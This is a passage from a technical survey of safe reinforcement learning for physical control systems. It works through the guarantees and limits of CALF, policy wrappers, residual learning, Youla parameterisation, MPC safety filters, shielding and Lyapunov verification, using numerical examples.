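The decay test in step 4 always compares the critic's new value for the plant's state with the value at the last success, however long ago that was. The policy therefore regains control only when the new value is lower than at every earlier success.

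The lower limit stops the critic from passing the test by outputting ever smaller values while the plant moves away from the target. For example, with C_low = 0.1 and a reference value of 10, a success is possible only within a distance of 10 from the target, since 0.1 × 10² = 10. This distance shrinks as the reference value falls.

Unlike a shield, CALF has no model, so it can check an action's effect only by observing the next state. A harmful action can therefore reach the plant, and the method does not protect against forbidden states.

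### Why the policy runs out of turns

The convergence proof counts the successes. Suppose the critic's value starts at 10 and the required drop is 0.1. After 99 successes, the value is at most 0.1. Another success would need a value of zero or less, which the lower limit allows only exactly at the target. So there are at most

(10 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 99

successful updates away from the target. After the last one, the fallback acts at every step, and by assumption it reaches the goal from wherever the plant happens to be. The proof doesn't require the critic to be accurate.

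If the fallback also has a uniform limit on how far it lets the plant stray, Osinenko and colleagues can bound the combined system's overshoot and its time to reach the goal. The time bound is the number of successes multiplied by the longest time the fallback may need. With 99 successes and 300 steps for the fallback, the bound is 29,700 steps.

The same count limits how much the policy can contribute. At 100 steps a second, 99 learned actions last less than a second, and the old controller chooses every action after that. This may be enough for a task that ends, such as docking or parking, because each episode starts a new count and the critic's learning carries over. On a chemical process that runs for months under constant disturbances, the policy would soon stop contributing. Reducing the required drop to 0.001 allows 9,999 successes but lengthens the bound on the reaching time about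 a hundredfold.

### CALF on a mobile robot

In *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to plants with random behaviour and tested CALF on a small wheeled robot. The robot had to drive to a target about 1.4 m away. A patch halfway along the direct line slowed it to 1 cm/s. The fallback was a simple steering rule that did not account for the patch.

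In simulation with 20 random seeds, CALF reached the goal in every episode. The standard algorithm PPO reached it in at most 30% of episodes, and a version of CALF without the fallback in about half. CALF also learned to avoid the patch, and its cost was close to that of model predictive control with a ten-step horizon. An earlier simulation by Osinenko and colleagues, with 25 seeds and a similar patch, gave much the same results, and plain SARSA, the learning algorithm CALF builds on, never reached the target.

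PPO had few episodes to learn from (training runs could be as short as 40), so the comparison shows that CALF is useful early in training, but not that it beats a fully trained PPO policy. The cost curves also include only the best quarter of episodes, and the physical robot only replayed the best runs.

The theorem doesn't explain the perfect success rate either. Yaremenko and colleagues list a required drop of 10⁻⁶, along with a maximum of 0.1. With the smaller value and their lower limit on the critic, the theorem permits at least about 200,000 successes. An episode had only 500 steps, so the limit on successes could not force a return to the fallback before the episode ended. The success rate is good experimental evidence for the switching rule, but the proof covers only what happens eventually.

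### Switching between finished policies

CALF has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-CALF*, avoid this by combining two policies after training. One policy earns high rewards, and the other is assumed to reach the goal. Each has its own critic, and a program records how far each critic's value has risen above its stored reference, as a fraction of that reference. If the rise is larger for the high-reward policy, this policy acts with probability pλᵗ at step t. Otherwise the goal-reaching policy acts. (If the values are negative, dividing by them reverses the comparison, so an improvement counts as a loss.)

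These probabilities shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, so the high-reward policy acts only finitely often with probability one. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.99, its expected number of turns is at most 80. The probability that it never acts again from step t onwards is at least

exp( −pλᵗ / ((1 − λ)(1 − pλᵗ)) ),

which is about 59% at step 500 and 99.7% at step 1,000.

A stronger theorem in the same paper is less convincing. It assumes that the goal-reaching policy stays within a given distance bound with probability 1 − ε, and concludes that the combined controller does so with the same probability. But the proof counts ε only once, even though the policy may take over many times and could exceed the bound after any takeover.

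The experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward as fast as possible. The combination scored 1,719 with a standard deviation of 54, compared with 1,684 for PPO and 1,632 for TD3. The gain over PPO is smaller than the standard deviation. PPO also served as the goal-reaching policy, although nobody had proved that it reaches any goal, so the experiment doesn't test the guarantee.

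### The policy wrapper

The 2026 wrapper by Malaniya and colleagues combines one trained policy, its critic and a classical fallback, all fixed during operation. The critic now estimates reward, so higher values are better. Outside the goal set, the policy acts if the critic's value is at least ν above the best value stored so far. If it isn't, the policy still acts with a probability that shrinks over time, as in Multi-CALF, and otherwise the fallback acts. Inside the goal set, the fallback always acts by default.

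The basic theorem requires an upper limit on the critic's value, which the program enforces by clipping. The limit makes the number of turns finite, as in CALF. The theorem also assumes that the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state.

If the fallback's choice depends only on the present state, that assumption implies that the fallback succeeds with probability one from every state. The chance of success is still at least 1 − ε from whatever state a run reaches, so a standard zero-one law applies. If the plant has a state from which the fallback cannot recover, such as a robot lying on its back, the assumption fails for every ε below 1.

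A second theorem bounds distances and times. Let β(d, t) limit the fallback's expected distance from the goal t steps after it starts at distance d. Let τ be the maximum number of turns that the critic can grant, and let C be 1 + τ plus the sum of the random-turn probabilities. If neither the start nor any learned action puts the plant further than δ from the goal, the expected distance never exceeds

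δ + C β(δ, 0).

The plant comes within d* of the goal in the first (τ + t + 1)ℓ steps with a probability of at least

P(t) − C β(δ, ℓ) / d*,

where P(t) is the probability of no random turn from step t onwards, and t and ℓ can be any whole numbers. The theorem requires a continuous critic whose high values occur only in a bounded region. It also forbids random turns where the critic's value is below its value at the start. Further conditions on the fallback give a similar bound for the time after which the plant stays near the goal.

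These bounds can be loose. For example, with τ = 99, random turns with probability 0.95ᵗ, δ = 5 and β(d, t) = 2d × 0.9ᵗ, the fallback alone brings the expected distance below 0.1 in 44 steps. For the wrapper, the theorem gives a 98.9% chance of coming within 0.1 during the first 39,900 steps. Its upper bound on the expected distance is 1,205, although the plant starts within 5 of the goal. The calculation now accounts for repeated takeovers, but the bound is too loose to help decide how much space a machine needs.

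### What the wrapper achieved

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in four simulated tasks, with policies saved at different stages of training. The table gives average returns over 100 trials in the "guarded" mode, where random turns account for about a tenth of the episode. The goal-reaching rate was 100% for every entry.

| Task | Fallback alone | Wrapper, poorly trained policy | Wrapper, well-trained policy | Share of fallback actions, well-trained policy |
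|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −376 | −203 | 85% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −763 | −614 | −481 | 85% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −1,889 | −498 | 83% |
| Treasure-collecting robot | −30 | −116 | 33 | 56% |

With a well-trained policy, the wrapper clearly improved on the fallback in all four tasks. On its own, the same policy ended in the goal set in only 77% of pendulum trials and 92% of cart-pole trials. A few well-timed learned actions can therefore improve control a great deal. But a poor policy can do considerable damage before the fallback brings the plant to the goal set, as happened with the underwater vehicle.

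The high share of fallback actions includes the time the fallback spends holding the plant in the goal set, so it doesn't mean that the wrapper mostly overruled bad proposals.

More random turns weakened the result within an episode. In the most permissive mode, a poorly trained policy left the pendulum upright at the end of only 2% of trials. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the fallback unlimited time.

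Constrained reinforcement learning was a strong alternative to the guarded wrapper. After enough training, policies penalised for missing the goal reached it in 99 to 100% of trials without any fallback. Early in training, however, their success rates ranged from 0 to 97%, while the wrapper always reached the goal. The wrapper took less than 0.3 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor, so computing time is unlikely to prevent its use.

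None of these results covers collisions or other forbidden states. The wrapper neither detects nor prevents them, so a simulated vehicle may drive through a wall on the way to its goal. An engineer who needs the vehicle both to reach its goal and to avoid forbidden states has to add a shield and prove that the shield doesn't stop the fallback from reaching the goal.

### Adding a correction to the old controller

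In residual reinforcement learning, the existing controller always acts and the policy adds a correction r, called the residual, so there is no switching between the two. Training can start with r = 0, which makes the first episode no worse than normal operation. The usual safety argument is that the residual is small, but how small it must be depends on how strongly the existing controller corrects deviations in the plant.

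Suppose the old controller halves the error x at each step, so that with a residual

x⁺ = 0.5x + r.

In a simple example, a stabilising controller halves the error x at each step and a learned policy adds a residual r. If r can be at most 0.1 in size, the error stays bounded but may not vanish, because a constant residual of 0.1 holds it at 0.2 (half of 0.2, plus 0.1, is 0.2). If r can be at most 0.4|x| in size, the next error is at most 0.9|x|, so the error converges to zero. With a limit of 0.6|x|, the policy could choose r = 0.6x, and the error would grow by 10% per step.

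A size limit can also rule out the best correction. Here r = −0.5x removes the whole error in one step, but its size exceeds the limit of 0.4|x|. A Lyapunov function allows a more precise rule. If |x| must fall by at least 10% at each step, then for positive x any r between −1.4x and 0.4x is acceptable, including −0.5x.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) builds this rule into training. The method adds a neural network to a linear regulator, with the network's last layer set to zero at the start. The regulator has a Lyapunov function, and the combined controller must retain a fixed share of the decrease in that function that the regulator achieves alone. The network is switched off in a small region around the target, so only the regulator handles the final approach.

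A learning step proposes a change to the network weights. The program runs the controller from a set of test states and checks whether the Lyapunov condition and the other constraints hold. It uses recent tests to estimate which weight changes are acceptable, and replaces the proposed change with the nearest acceptable one. If the new controller fails the test, the program makes its estimate more conservative and tries again. The safeguard acts on the weights during training, not on individual actions at run time.

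The researchers tested this on a simulated mass that slides along a line, with limits on its position, speed and force. They deliberately made the network imitate a bad expert that failed to stabilise the mass from many states. The learned controller moved towards the expert's behaviour but still stabilised the mass from the states where the regulator did. However, the stability theorem requires the Lyapunov condition to hold at every state in the region, and the program checks it only on sampled runs. A hard guarantee would need an additional proof covering the unsampled states.

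Checking each correction at run time is more direct, but the check may reject most of what the policy proposes. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, report this problem from their earlier research. Their baseline controller computed the torques for a robot arm from its equations of motion, and a learned policy added a bounded correction. A shield changed the correction whenever a learned Lyapunov function would not have fallen fast enough. On arms with many joints, the shield was active about 70% of the time, so it largely determined the corrections and left the policy little chance to improve anything.

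Their new design lets the policy adjust the torque controller's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to errors. The policy also sees a short history of the motion, because joint friction depends on past movement that current sensor readings don't reveal. On a simulated two-joint arm, the design reduced tracking error compared with a larger network by 12 percentage points when the friction's memory was short, and by 19 points when it matched the length of the history. With a longer memory the advantage disappeared, and four of ten training runs diverged or produced a policy that ignored the load. Adjusting gains also needs its own stability check, because a sequence of individually stable settings can be unstable, as with the matrices A and B.

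### Policies that are stable for every setting

The Youla parameterisation builds stability into the form of the controller, so the learner can choose any parameter values without a run-time check. However, the engineer needs an accurate model of the system being controlled.

Start again with the plant under its old controller, and add an outside push d:

x⁺ = 0.5x + r + d.

After each step, the program can calculate the push from d = x⁺ − 0.5x − r. The policy then uses past pushes, instead of the state, to choose r. If the model is exact, the calculated pushes don't depend on the policy's past actions, so the policy cannot create a feedback loop. Any policy whose output stays bounded when the pushes are bounded, and fades after they stop, will keep the plant stable.

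The simplest such rule is r = q × (the last push). Suppose a single push moves the plant from 0 to 1. One step later, the error is 0.5 + q. With q = −0.5, the error is zero, so this rule allows the ideal correction that the size limit excluded. With q = 100, the error jumps to 100.5 and then halves at each step. The plant is still stable, but it may hit something before the error shrinks.

For linear plants, this restriction excludes no stabilising linear controller, because every such controller can be written in Youla's form with a suitable stable system in place of q. If the plant is unstable by itself, the engineer first adds any controller that stabilises it, and the learner works on the stabilised system.

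Neural versions replace q with a recurrent network, which has an internal memory h. A simple one updates the memory by

h⁺ = tanh(Wh + Ud)

and computes r as a weighted sum of the entries of h. If the matrix W can never stretch a vector, and always shrinks it by at least 5%, the effect of old pushes fades. A program can ensure this by rescaling W after each learning step. Recurrent equilibrium networks achieve the same with a more flexible structure, so ordinary training methods can adjust their parameters freely. For a nonlinear plant, the argument also requires that the plant under its old controller settles after any correction that fades away.

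The argument fails when the model is wrong. Suppose the old controller really leaves 70% of the error at each step instead of half. The calculated push then includes 0.2x, which depends on the policy's earlier actions, so the feedback loop returns. With q = 2, the error eventually grows by about 7% per step, although the old controller alone would still settle the plant. If the engineer knows only that the true factor lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the plant is sure to be stable when q is between −1.5 and 1.5. The engineer can therefore no longer choose any setting freely, but must stay within a range that depends on the model error.

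Learning during operation needs similar care, because the network's parameters change while its memory is still active. Used alone, matrix A or B clears the memory in two steps, but alternating between them makes it grow. Rescaling every new W as described, so that it shrinks all vectors by at least 5%, prevents this growth. The limit excludes A and B because each can double a vector's length. The memory of old pushes then fades even while training continues.

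## Using model predictive control with a learned policy

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to predict future behaviour and make a new short plan at every step, whereas a Youla controller uses its model to work out the latest disturbance. The planning problem in MPC directly includes limits on states and actions. How much of MPC's stability theory applies to a learned policy depends on whether the policy sits in front of the planner, inside it or on top of it.

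### Why a short plan can be unstable

From the present state x₀, the planner looks for actions u₀ to uₙ₋₁ that minimise

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + F(xₙ).

The model predicts each next state, and every state and action must stay within its limits. The horizon n is the number of steps in the plan. The terminal cost F represents everything after the plan ends, and the last state xₙ must lie in a chosen terminal set.

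Leaving out the terminal cost F can make the controller unstable. For the earlier plant x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², a planner with a one-step horizon does nothing, because any action adds cost and the next state doesn't appear in the sum, so x doubles at every step. With a two-step horizon the planner holds x constant, and with three steps it halves x each time. A short horizon leaves out future costs, much as heavy discounting did. With a terminal cost of 5x², even the one-step planner shrinks x to a third of its value at each step.

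The stability proof needs a simple local controller κ that works inside the terminal set. It must keep the plant in that set, respect all limits there, and lower F at each step by at least the cost of the step:

F(x⁺) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)).

In the example, κ can be u = −(5/3)x. The step then costs 3.78x², and F falls by 4.44x².

Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from x. The planner applies the first action, and if the model is exact, the plant arrives where the plan predicted. The rest of the old plan, with one action from κ added at the end, is then a valid new plan. Compared with the old plan, it saves the first step's cost and adds one step of κ, which F has already paid for. The best new plan can only be cheaper, so

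V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x₀, u₀).

Therefore, if ℓ is positive away from the target and V meets some technical conditions near it, V is a Lyapunov function wherever a plan exists. This argument assumes no discounting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) notes that the discount factor is typically 1 in MPC and smaller in reinforcement learning.

### Why the next problem still has a solution

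The same shifted plan shows that a feasible plan will exist at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. Without a terminal set, the system can reach a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints.

Suppose a cart is at 6 m, moving at 3 m/s towards a wall at 10 m, and can brake at up to 2 m/s². The planner looks one second ahead, in two half-second steps, and only checks that the cart doesn't hit the wall in that time. It can accept a plan that accelerates at 2 m/s² for the first step, bringing the cart to 7.75 m at 4 m/s, and then brakes fully, bringing it to 9.5 m. But after the first step, no plan can pass the check, because even full braking would take the cart to 10.75 m within the next second. With full braking, the cart hits the wall at about 2.6 m/s.

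Requiring each plan to end with the cart at rest short of the wall prevents this. The cart can then stay there, so the old plan always has a safe continuation.

### The planner as a safety filter

A planner can guard a learned policy without knowing anything about the task. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. It drops the usual cost and looks for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal uₚ:

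minimise |u₀ − uₚ|, subject to the model, the limits and the terminal set.

A predictive filter passes the policy's proposed action unchanged if it has a safe continuation, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. A barrier-function filter also makes minimal corrections, but the engineer has to find the barrier first. The predictive filter searches for the safe continuation at run time, so the engineer supplies only the terminal set and a controller for it.

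Suppose the cart's policy proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s² at 6 m. With a first action a for half a second, the cart covers 1.5 + 0.125a metres, reaches 3 + 0.5a metres per second, and then needs (3 + 0.5a)²/4 metres to stop. These distances may add up to at most 4 m, so

a² + 14a − 4 ≤ 0,

which gives a ≤ 0.28. The proposed +2 would put the stopping point 1.75 m beyond the wall, so the filter reduces it to +0.28. Afterwards only full braking is safe.

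That plan lasts about 2.1 seconds. If the planning horizon were only 1.75 seconds, the cart would have to slow to 2.5 m/s by the end of the first step to stop in time, so the filter would make it brake at 1 m/s² where there is no danger. The alternative to a longer horizon is a larger terminal set. If the set contains every state from which the cart can still stop, one planned step is enough, and the filter becomes the proved braking rule described earlier.

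Wabersich and Zeilinger's terminal set doesn't have to be invariant. It only has to come with a controller that respects the limits from there on. A full-length plan may therefore fail to exist at the next step, and the filter keeps the last plan as a backup:

1. If a plan of length n exists, apply its first action.
2. If none exists, solve the problem again with a horizon of n − 1. The unused part of the last plan is one solution.
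3. After each further failure, shorten the horizon by one more step.
4. When the horizon reaches zero, the plant is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

This version assumes an exact model. For a model learned from data, the filter leaves a growing margin. It shrinks the limits on the state planned i steps ahead by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ),

where ε reflects the model error per step and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could pull the plant back towards the plan. The filter also keeps its plans within regions where the model is accurate enough, and these regions grow as data come in.

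The margins can rule out much of the allowed range. In their pendulum experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and 20 steps. By the formula, the last planned state has to stay within 62% of the limits, so an angle limit of 185 degrees shrinks to about 114. With 58 steps, the allowed range would shrink to nothing. A longer horizon helps the cart find plans, but when the plant is uncertain, it can tighten the limits so much that no plan meets them.

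Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem gives a probabilistic guarantee that the plant respects its limits at all times, provided that a plan exists at the start and the model error stays small enough with the required probability. For any ε, a small enough error bound exists, but the theorem doesn't give its value. They suggest finding it by simulation, as they did when choosing the pendulum's margins. The guarantee for a particular machine is therefore only as reliable as the sampling in those simulations. The theorem covers safety but not stability.

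In the experiment, the learner had to swing up a simulated pendulum without letting it pass 185 degrees, 5 degrees beyond upright. It started with data only from around the hanging position. After eight episodes of 70 steps, it brought the pendulum upright without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the learner broke the limit. This is a single demonstration in simulation, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

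### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes a shield that simulates the learned action followed by a fixed backup policy. If the backup reaches an invariant set within n steps without leaving the safe states, the shield allows the learned action. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy. Safety follows by induction because the plant always remains in a state from which the backup works.

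With full braking as its backup, the shield would reject the policy's proposed +2 and brake at 2 m/s², since it can't choose an acceleration in between. If the policy keeps proposing +2, the cart brakes for two steps, reaches 8 m at 1 m/s, and then accelerates again. This motion is jerky, but the shield only has to run a simulation, while the filter has to solve an optimisation problem. For a plant with complicated dynamics, the simulation is much easier to get right.

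Later versions improve the backup. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), a recovery policy drives the plant to an equilibrium, where a linear controller holds it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the reward lost to a fixed backup by planning a route back to safety that also earns as much reward as possible. But *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) argues that all these variants need a description of the safe states before they can plan.

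### Letting reinforcement learning tune the planner

The planner can replace the neural network instead of guarding it. Its cost function, model and limits contain numbers that reinforcement learning can adjust as it would adjust network weights. Solving the planning problem also produces most of the quantities needed to compute the gradient.

It may seem hopeless to learn a good policy through a planner with a wrong model. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is possible in principle, because a suitable change in the cost can cancel the model's error. Let Q(x, u) be the true optimal cost of taking action u and acting optimally afterwards, and let V be the true optimal value function. The planner should use the stage cost

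Q(x, u) − γV(x̂⁺),

where x̂⁺ is the next state according to the wrong model (or an average over its predictions, if it is random), and V as its terminal cost.

If the real plant is x⁺ = x + u, with cost x² + 2u² and no discount, the optimal rule is u = −0.5x, with V = 2x². A planner that uses the wrong model, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and plans far ahead with the original cost chooses u = −0.68x. With the corrected cost 0.12x² − 0.8xu + 2u², it chooses u = −0.5x, even though its model is still wrong.

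If the planner relies on a long horizon instead of the exact terminal cost, the optimal rule also has to stabilise the model. Gros and Zanon's counterexample is a model that doubles x. Under the optimal rule, this model's state grows by half at each step. The stabilising solution of the corrected problem is u = −1.33x, which still settles the real plant, but at about 2.6 times the optimal cost.

In practice nobody knows Q, so the learner adjusts the parameters by trial and error. In a small simulated example, the learned model parameters improved control but did not approach the real plant's values. The plant also often violated a state limit early in training, because the method turns state limits into large finite penalties, since learning can't work with infinite ones. Gros and Zanon say a robust planner is needed for critical limits.

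The second example was a simulated evaporator that had to keep its product above a minimum concentration. Tuning cut the operating cost by about 7% compared with a planner designed from the nominal model. The learned parameters kept the concentration higher, which avoided expensive violations. When tuning started from naive parameters, they had not converged after 100,000 samples, so a good initial design still matters.

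### What survives a parameter update

The stability argument in the 2019 paper covers only the planner's own model, and the real plant may behave differently. Zanon and Gros's robust planner gets closer to a guarantee for the real plant. It assumes that every prediction error lies in a set W and tightens the limits to allow for the worst of these errors. If feedback halves old errors at each step and W allows a new error of up to 0.1, a limit of 1 becomes 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825, and approaches 0.8.

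The learner may change W along with the other parameters, but it must reject any update that would leave an observed error outside W. Even so, the proof of recursive feasibility holds only while the parameters stay fixed. The table lists the conditions required for each property to hold when the parameters change.

| Property | What it needs after an update |
|---|---|
| Actions within actuator limits | Nothing, if learning leaves these limits fixed |
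| Some action at every step | Slack variables, which let the plan exceed state limits at a high price |
| State limits on the real plant | A set W that contains all real errors, margins and a terminal set recomputed to match, and a valid plan from the present state |
| Stability of the model | A positive stage cost and a terminal cost that still satisfies the decrease condition |
| Stability of the real plant | A robust proof that also covers the change of parameters |

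After an update, the planner still needs a valid plan from the present state, which is easy to overlook. After the filtered first step, the cart is at 7.54 m and moves at 3.14 m/s, with exactly enough room to stop. If an update lowers the model's braking from 2 to 1.8 m/s², the planner calculates a stopping distance of 2.74 m, but only 2.46 m is left. The program can wait for a valid plan before applying an update meant only to improve performance, but waiting doesn't help if the brakes really are that weak. Gros and Zanon describe a batch scheme in which the old planner runs the plant while a copy learns, so engineers can verify the new parameters before installing them.

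Stability has a similar problem, because frequent changes between settings that are each stable can destabilise a plant, as with the two alternating controllers earlier. In *Learning for MPC with stability & safety guarantees*, Gros and Zanon (2022) provided a formal theory, previously lacking, for preserving stability and safety through updates. The theory covers robust MPC in general, but they applied it only to linear MPC in simulation.

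Zanon and Gros point out that data alone can't rule out events that have not yet occurred, so W always rests on assumptions about the plant. The finite models earlier had the same limitation. In their linear model, every nonlinearity counts as a disturbance, which enlarges W and the margins. Nonlinear robust planners exist, but they are still conservative and usually take too long to compute.

Other methods accept a weaker guarantee or none. Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024), in *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control*, use a neural network as the stage cost and tune it by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one. They include stability information in the search and obtain a probabilistic guarantee, which they illustrate with a numerical example. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement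 Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) estimates from data which parameter settings are safe. *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which discusses learning the horizon, states that its method does not ensure recursive feasibility or stability. It suggests that an unstable result would point to a badly posed learning problem, but even if so, this does not protect the plant from instability.

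### Learned values and actor-critic planners

A more limited use of learning is to train a critic to serve as the terminal cost F. A good critic allows a much shorter horizon.

The plant x⁺ = 2x + u shows how accurate the critic has to be. The true optimal value is about 4.24x². If a poorly trained critic returns 0.8x² instead, a one-step planner that uses it as the terminal cost multiplies x by 1.11 at each step, so the plant diverges. A three-step planner with the same critic multiplies x by 0.40, close to the optimal 0.38. Planning further ahead reduces the effect of the critic's error but takes more computation. The stability proof still applies to neither planner, because 0.8x² doesn't satisfy the decrease condition. The proof holds for a learned terminal value only if someone verifies that condition throughout the terminal set.

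In actor-critic MPC, a 2024 method by Romero, Song and Scaramuzza, a network chooses the planner's parameters based on the current situation, and the planner uses them to compute an action. The parameters may change at every step, so the questions in the table arise at every step. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) mentions Lyapunov constraints and limits on sudden parameter changes as remedies, but lists computing time, safety risk and the need for data as drawbacks of planners tuned by reinforcement learning.

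### A learned correction on a walking robot

The planner can also serve as the baseline for a residual policy, as the simpler controllers did in the previous section. *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the MIT Humanoid, a 25-kilogram robot with 18 motorised joints. One hundred times a second, a planner computes joint torques from a simplified model, and a network adds a correction to the leg torques. The network's influence is very small at first, so training starts from a robot that can already walk.

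They compared three controllers in simulation: the planner alone, the planner with the residual, and a network trained from scratch with the same rewards. Compared with the planner alone, adding the residual widened the range of speeds the robot could follow by about 78% forwards, 12% sideways and 9% in turning. It also stopped the knees from colliding in fast turns, which the planner's optimization problem did not rule out. Although the residual was trained only on flat ground, the planner with the residual crossed uneven terrain where the planner alone soon fell.

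The network trained from scratch covered a similar range of speeds, but by vibrating the ankles and gliding across the floor. Jeon and colleagues think it exploited errors in the simulator and would be unlikely to work on the robot. The main benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning was therefore a believable gait with little reward tuning, not a higher speed. More elaborate rewards, which they deliberately left out, might have produced a usable gait from scratch.

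They demonstrated the real robot walking forwards, walking sideways and turning, but avoided risky tests to protect the hardware. They report no success rates for these trials, and all the percentages above come from simulation.

Residual MPC has no stability proof, and it would be hard to add one. The planner has neither a terminal set nor a specially designed terminal cost, so it has no stability guarantee that could extend to the residual. Shortly before a foot lands, the residual's torques also point almost exactly against the planner's, so a proof that treats the residual as a small disturbance wouldn't cover it. Jeon and colleagues suspect that these opposing torques make the robot robust to badly timed contacts, and they may well be right.

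### Computing time and lost plans

Planning is slower than evaluating a network, especially in training, where thousands of simulated robots each need a new plan at every step. In Jeon and colleagues' work, one simulation step for 1,000 robots took about half a second on a graphics card. A training run of 1,000 updates took three to four hours, compared with about half an hour without the planner. The planner was fast enough to run on the robot, where an ordinary processor could solve the problem 200 to 300 times a second, but only with the simplified model and a solver that stops early.

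The solver can sometimes stop early without losing the guarantee. A safety filter needs only a valid plan, so stopping early just changes the policy's action more than necessary. The stability argument also holds for a suboptimal plan if its objective value is no higher than that of the previous plan shifted forward in time. The program can start the solver from this shifted plan and use it if the solver finds nothing better in time. This works only if the shifted plan is still valid, which again depends on the model.

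A disturbance larger than the margins can leave the filter with no valid plan. Suppose a gust pushes the cart 6 centimetres further towards the wall just when it has exactly enough room to stop. The filter's planning problem then has no solution, and shortening the horizon doesn't help. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second planning problem that always has a solution. It allows the plan to exceed the state limits, penalises the excess, and steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works. They prove that this set of states is asymptotically stable under the recovery controller. For the cart, the recovery plan is to brake fully, but the cart still travels about 6 centimetres past the limit before it can back away. This is harmless if the engineer has set the limit half a metre in front of the wall, but if the limit is the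 wall itself, the cart hits it at about 0.5 m/s.

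## Proving stability with a Lyapunov function

In MPC, the optimal value function can serve as a Lyapunov function, so the stability proof comes with the controller. To prove that a neural policy is stable, an engineer has to find a Lyapunov function and show that it decreases at every state in a region, including states that no simulation visited. The usual procedure alternates between training and checking.

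1. Choose a candidate V, such as the plant's energy, a quadratic function from a linear regulator, or a neural network.
2. Train the policy, and often V as well, on sampled states. The program penalises every sample where V is not positive or does not fall.
3. Let a verifier search the whole region for states where V fails to fall, leaving out a small neighbourhood of the target.
4. If the verifier finds such states, add these counterexamples to the training data and return to step 2.
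5. If it finds none, pick the largest level c for which the set V ≤ c fits inside the region. The proof covers the starts in this set.

Step 5 is easy to skip. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) test their verifier on the plant dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, in a box where both variables run from −10 to 10. They count the whole box as certified. But at the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the state leaves the box, and a check limited to the box does not cover what happens after that. The state does come back, because this plant is stable from every starting point, but showing this takes a separate proof.

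The same plant shows why researchers use neural networks for V. It is stable everywhere, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane, so a search restricted to polynomials would fail.

### From switching rules to trained certificates

The earliest method, from Perkins and Barto (2002), needed no verifier. As Kushwaha and Biron describe it, an engineer designed several controllers using Lyapunov functions, and the learner chose only when to switch between them. If one controller halves x at each step and another multiplies it by −0.8, both lower V = x², so V falls under any sequence of switches. The system is therefore stable even with an untrained learner, unlike the earlier system that alternated between matrices A and B, which had no common Lyapunov function. However, the learner can only choose among actions that the engineer's controllers would take.

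Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) gave the learner more freedom and checked the result. Their method learns a model of the plant and uses it to test whether the Lyapunov function V decreases at the points of a grid, as Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*. From 2019 onwards, researchers also trained V as a neural network and used a solver to check it.

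Some methods stop after the training step. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) trains the policy so that a value function of the cost falls along its trajectories. This encourages stability but does not prove that the value falls at states the training data missed. (CALF tests for a fall at run time, but only at states the plant visits.)

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) first train a policy and V together on states from inside and outside the region that V currently marks as stable. Sampling both inside and outside matters because the final region in their cart-pole task filled less than 1% of the training box, so random samples nearly always fell outside it. In a second stage, they train on counterexamples.

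With both stages, every cart-pole run ended in a formal proof. With only the first stage, every controller passed the simulation test, but none passed formal verification. With only the second, none passed even the simulation test. Counterexamples can repair a controller that nearly works, but here they were not enough to produce a working one from scratch.

### A grid check by hand

Take the plant x⁺ = 0.5x with V = x², on the interval from −1 to 1. In one step, V changes by

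D(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x²,

so V obviously falls everywhere except at zero. A program that can only evaluate D at single points has to work harder to show this.

Suppose the program evaluates D at 101 points, 0.02 apart, so that every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. The slope of D is −1.5x, so its maximum size on this interval, called the Lipschitz constant, is 1.5. Between grid points, D can therefore be at most 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015 higher than at the nearest one. A grid point passes if 0.75x² is more than 0.015, which means |x| is above about 0.14. The 15 points from −0.14 to 0.14 fail. The first points to pass are ±0.16, and each covers the states within 0.01 of it, so the program has proved that V falls from |x| = 0.15 outwards.

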